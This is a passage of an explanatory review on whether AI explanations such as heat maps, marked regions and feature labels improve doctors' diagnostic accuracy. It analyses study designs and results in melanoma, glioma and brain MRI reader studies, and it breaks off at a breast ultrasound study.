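# Do AI explanations help doctors diagnose? The experiments and their results

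## How to test whether an explanation helps a doctor

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's scan, photograph, test results or written record and returns a probable diagnosis. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn from many cases with a known diagnosis by adjusting their internal weights. Nobody can read the reasons for a single answer from those weights, so developers often add an explanation. In this field, an explanation is anything shown beside the answer that is meant to tell the doctor why the system gave it. The techniques for producing explanations are called explainable AI, or XAI.

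The argument for AI explanations is that a doctor who sees the grounds for an answer can accept it when the grounds are good and overrule it when they are bad, and so should diagnose more accurately than a doctor who sees only the answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The earliest date from 2019, and 23 appeared in 2025. Many of them cannot settle whether explanations improve diagnosis, because of what they measured or what they compared.

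### Kinds of explanation

The most common explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, a colour overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Grad-CAM, used in 20 of the 51 studies, works on the last layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the image. It computes how strongly the score for the chosen diagnosis depends on the signals in that layer and colours the regions with the largest effect. Occlusion is cruder but easier to understand. The program covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes.

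A heat map shows where to look, but the doctor has to work out what is there. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a study of lung cancer screening, radiologists described the areas an AI had picked out on CT scans. They agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas.

A marked region is a box or outline around the suspected disease, like the mark a radiologist would draw. The network has to learn locations as well as diagnoses. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) describes a system that derives its boxes from existing radiology reports that state where the disease is.

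Similar-case explanations show images of earlier or typical cases with the diagnosis the AI proposes. One method converts each stored image into a list of numbers and retrieves the cases whose numbers are closest to those of the patient's image. Some networks make the comparison part of the diagnosis itself, classifying an image by matching its parts against prototypes learned in training. A related method, the counterfactual, changes the input just enough to change the prediction, so that the doctor can see what would have led to a different answer.

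Explanations can also name features, such as a symptom, a laboratory value or an irregular border. A method called LIME varies the inputs slightly, measures how the prediction changes and lists the features that affected it most. A concept bottleneck network first predicts clinical features that a doctor would recognise and then derives the diagnosis from them.

Language models write rationales piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. A chain-of-thought explanation is a rationale that leads step by step to the proposed diagnosis. A fluent rationale may not describe the computation that produced the answer, and explanations in other forms can have the same problem. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, note that an explanation method may be unfaithful, meaning that its output does not reflect the inner workings of the model it is supposed to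 explain.

### Three types of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and involves no people. In one experiment that Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite, researchers blanked out the features that each explanation method had marked as important and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A large fall suggests that the method had found features the classifier used. Such tests are cheap and suit methods at an early stage.

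Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually lay people, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation and the input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as the most rigorous in their review is close to this type. Its researchers randomly assigned 118 participants to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did better than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, so the result is little evidence of what a radiologist would do with the same pictures.

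In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that the best test of a system meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease is "doctors performing diagnoses". They also wanted explanations made by people as a baseline, and conceded that experts' time makes such experiments expensive.

Only an application-grounded study directly tests whether an explanation helps a doctor. Simpler tests check for properties that someone believes are useful, such as faithfulness or clarity, but it remains a hypothesis that these properties lead to better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this link among the field's open problems, as nobody knew which proxies indicated success in which applications.

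A study is application-grounded only if doctors diagnose with the explanation in front of them and somebody scores their diagnoses. Marcinkevičs and Vogt add that researchers need to compare the scores with those under "a reasonable baseline", and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

### The three conditions a study needs

Call the doctors' accuracy without AI *N*. Call their accuracy with prediction-only support *P*; here they see the AI's diagnosis, with or without a confidence score, and no explanation. Call their accuracy with the same diagnosis plus an explanation *E*. Then

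- the prediction is worth *P* − *N*,
- the explanation is worth *E* − *P*,
- and a comparison of explained AI with no AI yields *E* − *N*, the sum of the two.

The unaided condition, *N*, is still needed. An explanation may undo part of the harm done by a poor AI and still leave doctors worse off than if they had worked alone, and only a comparison with *N* can show that. But a study without *P* cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, however large a difference it finds.

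*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models on brain MRI reports. The best was DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, which was then tested with six radiologists, three with two to four years of experience and three with nine to twelve. The radiologists read the written findings from 500 examinations, without the scans, and named the diagnoses, which is only part of the clinical task. They first worked alone. At least six weeks later, they went through the same cases again with DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and reasoning shown together. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds a case.

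Sixteen percentage points is a large gain, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of it, if any, came from the reasoning. If the radiologists would have reached 87% with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning added 3.6 points, and if they would have reached 93%, it lowered their accuracy by 2.4. Both figures are plausible. On the larger set of 4,293 reports, DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 87.1% when it gave one diagnosis, so a radiologist who copied its answers without reading the rationale might have gained about 12 points. That comparison is rough, because the reports were different and because in the reader study the model gave three candidate diagnoses for difficult cases. Every radiologist also did the unaided session first, so practice or memory of the cases may account for a little of the gain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

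*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain over a clinical prediction rule, a conventional scoring method that doesn't use AI. Participants caught one in ten sick patients with the rule (a sensitivity of 0.10) and about six in ten with AI. But one of the three AI groups saw figures on the AI's general performance instead of an explanation, and average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three. The explanations therefore made almost no difference to sensitivity, although the title could suggest that they did.

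Reviewers can also credit explanations with improvements that came mostly from the AI's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues list, among the positive effects on decision-making, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in a study of neurosurgeons reading brain MRI. Later in the same review, they report that the prediction alone had already brought the neurosurgeons to 87.7%, and that the further rise with explanations was not statistically significant. They count 23 positive results among 34 studies of decision-making, but they accept either "no AI" or "AI without explanation" as the baseline, so the count doesn't show how many explanations helped.

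Some studies include the missing condition, AI predictions without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists reached 79.9% balanced accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of diseased cases found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). The 2.8-point gain is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1's 16 points, but it measures the effect of the explanations alone. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses under all three conditions. The group was small and the task was treatment, but the same design would work for diagnosis.

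The order of the conditions also matters. If every doctor sees the bare prediction first and the explanation afterwards, the measured effect of the explanation includes the effect of looking at the case a second time. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order, or by randomly assigning each doctor to one condition, which requires more doctors.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

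Even a correct subtraction can mislead if it uses only one overall figure, because doctors can misuse an AI in two opposite ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation should reduce both, but one that only makes the AI more convincing will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

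To measure over-reliance and under-reliance strictly, researchers need to know what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then decided. Among cases where the first answer differed from the AI's, over-reliance was the share of wrong AI answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the share of right AI answers that they didn't switch to. Cases of initial agreement were left out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer whether a person relied on the AI if they already agreed with it.

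Many studies with doctors collect no first answer. They can still report accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, and a simple formula links those two figures to the total. If *p* is the AI's own accuracy on the test cases, then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

When there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who makes an error has either rejected correct advice from the AI or agreed with incorrect advice. When there are more than two, a doctor may also rightly reject the AI's answer but choose another wrong one.

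To illustrate the formula, suppose that doctors who see only the AI's prediction diagnose correctly in 90% of the cases the AI gets right and 40% of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose also that adding an explanation makes them follow the AI more often, which changes the figures to 95% and 20%.

| AI's own accuracy on the test cases | Doctors with prediction only | Doctors with explanation | Difference |
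|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 57.5% | −7.5 points |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 91.25% | +3.75 points |

The doctors behave identically in all three rows. The explanation's effect on overall accuracy changes only because the proportion of AI errors among the test cases changes. In general, an explanation of this kind raises overall accuracy if *p* times the gain on the AI's right answers exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss on its wrong ones. Experimenters often plant extra errors to see how doctors cope with them, and an overall result from such a test does not transfer to a clinic where the AI errs less often. Separate accuracies for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong transfer better, though doctors who meet frequent errors may also grow more suspicious of the AI.

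How often doctors agree with the AI is an even worse guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the user overrules only the AI's wrong answers, but 33.3% if the user overrules only its right ones.

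Wang and colleagues' reader study shows slight signs of over-reliance. The diagnosis changed with AI support in 128 of the 500 cases, and 24 of those changes were for the worse. Junior radiologists did not improve at diagnosing subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, which DeepSeek-R1 in several cases mistook for a subdural haematoma. Wang and colleagues suspect that the less experienced readers accepted its error. The study could not show whether the written reasoning made the wrong diagnosis more persuasive, because it had no condition in which readers saw the prediction without the reasoning.

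### Why liking an explanation is no evidence that it works

Ud Din and colleagues found that 21 of the 51 imaging studies collected opinions or expert checks without measuring whether explanations changed what clinicians did. The opinions are mostly favourable. Of the 22 studies that explicitly assessed clinical usefulness, 20 reported a positive result. Six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong, and two of them reported a positive result.

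Doctors can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them diagnose, because a rating measures what the reader thinks of the explanation, while both accuracies in the formula depend on what the reader then decides. A persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis will do harm, but the doctor it persuades may still rate it highly because they don't know it is wrong. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed experiments with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested how explanations affected performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

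In a survey, Wagner and Schlippe showed chest X-rays with AI diagnoses to 33 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 15% were medical students. The participants rated eight forms of explanation, as well as no explanation, on scales from 1 to 5. 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. Their favourite explanation was a box around the suspected disease together with a written report, which scored 4.18 for understandability. Heat maps scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for no explanation.

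Each form of explanation came with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all the forms, 50% of participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the favourite, the box and report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. Doctors can therefore rate an explanation highly and still make many mistakes when using it. Proving that the box and report did harm would require the error rate for the same X-rays with the bare prediction, and two X-rays per form are too few for a firm ranking in any case. In one example printed in the paper, the diagnosis is atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, but the report offered as its explanation describes a small pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. A careful reader could catch that contradiction, but a rating of the format would not show whether anyone had.

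Doctors may not distinguish between explanations when they rate them. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians judged two kinds of explanation for diagnoses of genetic syndromes from facial photographs: a heat map and a relevance score for each facial region. Their usefulness ratings for the two were strongly correlated, and they used the two names interchangeably in their comments.

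In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read ten real cases of brief loss of consciousness and decided whether each was an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. They then rated three machine-made arguments for each case. The first listed the two features that most supported the diagnosis, the second described how the features would have to differ for the diagnosis to change, and the third ruled out the alternatives. The physicians found the arguments reasonably comprehensible and the list of supporting features the most plausible, but most said they would not use anything similar to explain the case to a colleague. Their own explanations, written beforehand, often ruled out other diagnoses, even though they gave lower ratings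 to the machine's arguments that did the same.

None of this shows whether explanations make diagnoses more accurate, which Liedeker and colleagues did not set out to measure. The physicians made their diagnoses before they saw any argument. In eight of the ten cases they had all agreed on the correct diagnosis, so an explanation would have had hardly any errors to prevent. The study used real doctors and real cases, but to test diagnosis it would also have needed the doctors to diagnose the cases after seeing the arguments.

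Such studies are still useful for finding out what to build. In follow-up interviews, Liedeker's physicians said they lacked information on how reliable the explanations were and how uncertain the prediction was. A surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* made a similar complaint about heat maps: "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". These doctors were partly asking for a confidence score, which prediction-only support can include. Researchers who add the score only when they add the explanation will not know which of the two helped.

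## Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and in its early stages it is hard to tell from an ordinary mole, or nevus. Dermatologists examine suspicious spots through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying glass, and a biopsy can later settle the diagnosis. Researchers therefore have large collections of images with known diagnoses, and they can ask dermatologists to read these images with different kinds of AI support.

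### Probabilities and similar cases

Later work in this field builds on *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), in which Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues compared several forms of AI output. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. Each participant diagnosed an image alone, choosing among seven conditions, and then again with one form of AI support.

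Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI gave a probability for each of the seven conditions, but did not improve when it gave only the probability that the spot was malignant. Three of the seven conditions counted as malignant, and a single probability could not distinguish between them.

Showing readers similar cases did not help either. For each of the seven conditions, the program retrieved the four stored images most similar to the patient's. Readers took 16.5 seconds to answer with these images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged few of the images, and fewer as they went on.

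Tschandl and Rinner showed doctors the similar cases instead of a prediction, so the doctors had to infer the likely diagnosis from 28 small pictures. The experiment therefore did not measure what similar cases would add to a stated diagnosis, which is the comparison *E* − *P*. The result suggests that doctors will neglect an explanation that takes a lot of work to use.

In a follow-up with 155 readers, the researchers altered the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis. A median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and the altered probabilities misled experts as well as beginners. Tschandl and Rinner left open whether explanations would protect doctors against such errors.

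The researchers found a use for heat maps in teaching. For actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, the maps showed that the network gave unusual weight to the skin around the spot. The researchers guessed that the network was responding to sun damage there, and taught medical students to look for it. The 189 students then identified 47.3% of actinic keratoses, up from 32.5%. The researchers had already interpreted the maps across many images, so the students only needed to learn the conclusion.

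### An AI trained on dermatologists' reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, wanted explanations that named a feature as well as showed where it was. They argued that ordinary heat maps invite confirmation bias, because a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature inside the coloured area will assume that the AI reacted to it, when the AI may have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

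The researchers trained their AI on 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi from the public HAM10000 collection. Fourteen board-certified dermatologists, who knew the diagnosis in each case, chose the features that supported it from a fixed list and outlined them on the image. The list has ten signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns, thick branched lines and black dots near the edge, and eight signs of nevi, such as "only one pattern and only one colour".

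The network learned both to name the features and to look for them where the dermatologists had. In training, it minimised a combined penalty,

*L* = *L*<sub>C</sub> + 10 *L*<sub>A</sub>.

*L*<sub>C</sub> is the penalty for naming the wrong features, and *L*<sub>A</sub> is the penalty for finding them in the wrong place. To calculate *L*<sub>A</sub>, the program makes a Grad-CAM heat map *A* for each feature and compares it with the dermatologists' outline *H*, using the formula 2*AH* / (*A* + *H*). The result is 1 if the two match perfectly and 0 if they do not overlap. *L*<sub>A</sub> is 1 minus the average of these results over all features and images.

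The finished system classifies a lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two signs of melanoma. The doctor sees text with the diagnosis, the name of each detected feature and whether the evidence for that feature is strong. An outline marks the region that most influenced each feature's detection. The team chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

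On test images, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, against 80% for an ordinary network trained without the dermatologists' notes, so adding explanations did not reduce accuracy. The system made each diagnosis by counting the features it named, so those features were the actual basis for it. The version that the team built for their 2025 study has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it can also learn from images without notes. Balanced accuracy rose to 86.5% on a new test set, but the link between features and diagnosis is weaker because the diagnosis no longer follows from the features by a fixed rule.

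### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians (82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant) completed three rounds. Each clinician read 15 images, made up of seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat. In the first round they worked without AI, and also picked and outlined the features behind their diagnoses. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation. The images and their order stayed the same across rounds, which were at least two weeks apart.

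Dermatologists' mean balanced accuracy was 66.2% on their own, 72.3% with the AI's prediction and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The prediction raised accuracy by about 6 points, and the explanation added 0.9. The p-value for the explanation's effect was 0.34, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three.

Confidence and trust rose more clearly. After each image, participants rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, both statistically significant. But the average scores, weighted over all images, rose only roughly 3.5% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The reported percentages are probably larger because they average the percentage change on each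 image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

These modest effects may not come from the AI's reasons alone, because participants learned how strong the AI's evidence was only in the third round. The AI's certainty seems to have had some influence, since participants in that round were slightly more confident when it was certain than when it was not (7.82 against 7.69). Their trust in the AI did not differ.

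Participants also agreed with the AI more often once they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, every error was either correct advice rejected or wrong advice accepted. If agreement rises by *a* points and accuracy by *c* points, then, as shares of all cases,

- correct advice accepted rises by (*a* + *c*) / 2,
- and wrong advice accepted rises by (*a* − *c*) / 2.

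Here *a* is 2.4 and *c* is 0.9. The explanations led doctors to accept correct advice in about 1.65% more of the cases and wrong advice in about 0.75% more, and the second increase cancelled almost half the gain from the first. In the direct figures, participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, but the increase was not statistically significant.

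The features that the AI named overlapped with a clinician's about as much as two clinicians' features overlapped with each other for the same lesion. The averages were 0.27 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, but it also means that experts often gave different reasons. When both diagnosed melanoma, participants trusted the AI somewhat more if its features matched theirs (a correlation of 0.23). There was no such effect for nevi. When the AI called a lesion a nevus, the reason it usually gave was "melanoma simulator", a label that one of the dermatologists who annotated the training data had given to most nevi and that many participants did not accept.

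### What the eye-tracking study measured

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by the same group, recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, as many as the group could recruit. Webcams tracked 51 of them, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device. Each dermatologist read 16 images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi, first with only the AI's prediction and then with explanations.

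The 2.8-point gain in balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%, had a p-value of 0.013, so a difference this large would be unusual if explanations had no effect. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The gain was 3.2 points in the webcam group and 2.3 points in the smaller group that used the dedicated device, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

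The effect was small by the usual standards, with a Cohen's *d* (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of 0.29. Each image was worth 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points equals less than half an image per dermatologist, or about 34 more correct answers out of 1,216.

Agreement with the AI also rose, from 85.5% to 87.4% of the 753 readings with reported figures. By the same formulas, the share of all cases in which dermatologists accepted correct advice rose by about 2.3 percentage points, while the share in which they accepted wrong advice fell by about 0.5 points. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures cover more readings than the agreement figures. Still, they suggest that accuracy improved mostly because dermatologists accepted more correct advice, and that the explanations did little to help them spot the AI's errors.

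Among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis, the benefit did not depend on self-reported experience (correlation −0.08). In 2024 the correlation was weakly positive (0.2). People active in scientific discussion of dermoscopy gained from explanations, and those who rarely practised it lost most. Chanda's team point out that they measured experience by use of the dermatoscope in 2024 and by years in dermatology in 2025. An explanation in technical vocabulary might well help only those who know the vocabulary, but the only evidence for this is the weak correlation from 2024.

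The eye trackers recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. More fixations usually indicate greater mental effort or uncertainty. Dermatologists fixated more when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both when it gave only a prediction (19.6 against 14.2 fixations per image) and when it also gave explanations (22.7 against 16.7). More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations than less experienced ones.

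Both counts were higher with explanations, unsurprisingly, since there was more on the screen to look at. Yet the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where the team is based, announced that explanations reduced fatigue. Its press release on the study, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, cites a drop in effort on difficult cases as evidence.

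The data hardly support that. The researchers rated an image as difficult if dermatologists disagreed about it. The correlation between difficulty and fixations was 0.14 when dermatologists saw only the AI's prediction and 0.01 when they also saw explanations, so difficult images no longer drew more fixations than easy ones. But these figures combine two groups that used different eye trackers. Within each group, the correlation when explanations were shown was 0.13, and among those wearing the dedicated device it had not fallen at all. Combining the groups may have hidden the pattern, because the two trackers record very different numbers of fixations. The study also did not measure fatigue directly. The paper more cautiously suggests that explanations did not reduce mental effort but may have redirected it.

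### Could practice explain the gain?

Every dermatologist first saw the AI's prediction alone, then saw the same images in the same order about three weeks later with the explanation. The 2.8-point difference therefore includes any effect of seeing the images a second time. Chanda's team did not tell participants that the images were repeats, and they cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

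That makes it less likely that participants remembered particular lesions, but they could still have improved with practice, for example by getting used to the software or to the AI's advice. The gain averaged less than half an extra correct answer per person, so a small practice effect could explain all of it.

The 2024 study is some evidence against a large practice effect, because explanations also came last in that study and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. But this was the participants' third round, and most of the improvement from practice may have come by the second.

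Fatigue is a less likely cause. A session took about 10 to 12 minutes, and the researchers limited it to 16 images because participants in a pilot study tired after 20. Boredom with a repeated task would be more likely to lower the second score, hiding part of a real benefit. The researchers acknowledge that differences in diligence could have raised or lowered the scores.

The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of dermatologists, so it does not show how much the result would vary with other lesions. The study used 48 lesions, half of them melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. The dermatologists had no information about the patients. They also never read the images without AI support, so the study cannot show how much either form of support improved on their own judgement.

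### Why the 2024 and 2025 results differ

The two studies' results are closer than they appear, although only the later study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

| | Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| AI's own balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| With prediction only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
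| With explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Difference | 0.9 points (p-value 0.34) | 2.8 points (p-value 0.013) |
| Improved | 45% | 45% |
| Got worse | 29% | 26% |
| Did not change | 26% | 29% |

The proportions of participants who improved, got worse or stayed the same are nearly identical in the two studies. The sizes of the changes differ, but with so few images per person, size is an unstable measure. The p-values imply that each average difference has a standard error of about one point. If explanations had the same true effect in both studies, chance would still produce a gap of 1.9 points or more about one time in five. The average of the two results, weighted by precision, is about 1.7 points. That figure includes any effect of practice, because explanations came last in both studies. The studies are also not fully independent, because participants could be credited as collaborators and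 more than a dozen names appear in both papers.

Chanda's team offer three reasons why the later study might have found a larger effect. The first is that participants in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust, while in 2025 they only had to diagnose. But participants gave these ratings in both AI rounds in 2024, so the ratings could explain the larger effect only if they interfered more with reading explanations than with reading predictions alone.

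The better AI is a more convincing reason, since extra agreement with an AI does more good when it makes fewer mistakes.

The third reason they give is that the 2025 system showed only the explanation it was most confident of, whereas the 2024 system showed every explanation, including doubtful ones. But according to the 2024 paper's methods section, participants saw a separate explanation for each feature the AI had detected with certainty, and a doubtful one only if there was no certain one. A single explanation may still be easier to use than several, but the team changed the AI, the task and the display at once, so their results cannot show which change mattered.

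## Specialists reading brain, breast and retina images

The melanoma explanations outlined features and named them, but the heat maps and boxes more common in medical imaging only mark a location. Experiments on brain tumours, breast tumours and brain haemorrhage have tested whether these marks help specialists who already have the AI's diagnosis.

### Grading brain tumours

A glioma is a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells. Its most aggressive form, glioblastoma, is grade IV on the World Health Organization's scale, and the grade helps surgeons decide whether to operate aggressively, take a biopsy or wait. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons to tell glioblastomas from grade II and III gliomas on 25 MRI scans. Twelve were attending neurosurgeons, two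 were fellows and 21 were residents, who are still in training. This is the neurosurgery study that Ud Din and colleagues list among the positive results.

For each scan, the neurosurgeon first chose a grade unaided, then saw the AI's grade and could change the answer. After seeing a heat map over the scan, the neurosurgeon gave a final answer. The AI's grade was correct for 22 of the 25 scans.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.002) and the heat map added another 0.8 (p = 0.35). Each scan counted for 4 points, so the heat map led to about one more correct scan for every five neurosurgeons. The AI alone scored 88.0%, and the neurosurgeons did not do significantly better than that with either form of support.

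Even the 5.2-point gain may overstate how much the prediction helped. Six participants stopped early, three of them after only two scans, and the averages count them the same as participants who read all 25. Jin and colleagues also report counts for the 759 readings. If every reading is weighted equally, the prediction raised accuracy by 3.7 points and the heat map by 0.7.

The same counts show how the neurosurgeons did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

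| | Accuracy when the AI was right (670 readings) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (89 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| Prediction only | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| Prediction and heat map | 91.9% | 48.3% |

The prediction helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. The heat map changed little in either case. It did not undo the harm from wrong predictions, which is what developers most hope an explanation will do.

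The neurosurgeons answered before they saw the AI's grade, which allows a strict measure of their reliance on it. In 50 readings, their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. They switched to the AI's grade in 8 of these, an over-reliance rate of 16%. In another 94 readings, their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in 58 of these, an under-reliance rate of 62%.

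Before seeing the heat map, the neurosurgeons rejected a correct AI grade in 58 readings and agreed with a wrong one in 47, so there were many errors to correct. After seeing it, they changed their answer in only 13 of the 759 readings, nine times for the better and four times for the worse. In six of the nine improvements they accepted the AI's correct grade, and in the other three they dropped a wrong grade they had shared with the AI.

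The figures for wrong predictions come from only three scans. Jin and colleagues question the official diagnosis of one of them, so one of the three predictions may not have been an error.

### Why the heat map added so little

Jin and colleagues interviewed five participants and examined written comments to look for reasons. The neurosurgeons valued the heat map because it pointed out features that were easy to miss, and when they disagreed with the AI, some used the map to check it. But they often could not tell what the coloured areas meant. One asked about a highlighted region, "Was it central necrosis?" Necrosis is dead tissue, common in the core of a glioblastoma. The neurosurgeon decided that the colour could not mean necrosis, because the map had left a larger area of necrosis uncoloured.

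Other maps coloured parts of the brain outside the tumour. Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps lacked a description of the highlighted feature and a reason why it pointed to one grade and not the other, both of which a doctor needs to check a diagnosis. They suggest combining heat maps with text, which is roughly what the melanoma system did.

A plausible map was also an unreliable sign of a correct prediction. The neurosurgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. Among the four examples printed in the paper, one correct prediction had a map that scored 3.1 and one wrong prediction had a map that scored 6.7. A doctor who judged the AI by its maps would have misjudged both predictions. Jin and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the range, so they do not show how often this happens. The map that scored 6.7 also belongs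 to the scan with the doubtful diagnosis.

The maps fit poorly with clinical reasoning even though Jin and colleagues chose the method carefully. They compared 16 ways of making heat maps and chose SmoothGrad because its maps were the most faithful to the network's decision process. The neurosurgeons still could not use these maps to catch the AI's errors.

The design may have hidden some of the heat map's benefit, because the neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw it, and people are often reluctant to change an answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this anchoring effect from the effect of the map. But the neurosurgeons gave all three answers in one sitting, which avoids the main weakness of the melanoma studies, a gap of weeks in which participants may have changed.

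Many participants usually declined to see the heat map, which was optional for each scan. Twenty-three of the 35 chose to see it for fewer than three scans in ten, including five who never did, while three chose to see it every time. Participants were more likely to ask for it when they disagreed with the AI.

A p-value of 0.35 does not prove that the heat map had no effect. The researchers had estimated from a pilot study that 13 participants would be enough to detect the effect of the prediction, which is much larger. Detecting a true gain of one point would take far more doctors.

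In 2019, Sayres and colleagues published *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Integrated gradients is another way of making heat maps. Jin and colleagues report that the AI's prediction improved the doctors' accuracy in that study too, and that the heat map didn't improve it further. They cite the same pattern in two experiments with lay people, one on guessing ages and one on decisions in criminal justice.

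### Marked regions on breast ultrasound

A marked region should be easier to read than a heat map. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested marked regions with 28 clinicians in the United States. Seventeen were radiologists, five oncologists, and six had other roles in breast cancer care, such as surgery. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, with an AI that had reached 81% accuracy.

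The clinicians began with ten images and no AI. They then went through four kinds of support, with ten images for each:

- the AI's diagnosis alone,
- the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three categories,
- the diagnosis and probabilities with the tumour's estimated location,
- and the same with areas of high and low confidence marked within the location.

The first two are prediction-only support, and the explanation begins with the location.

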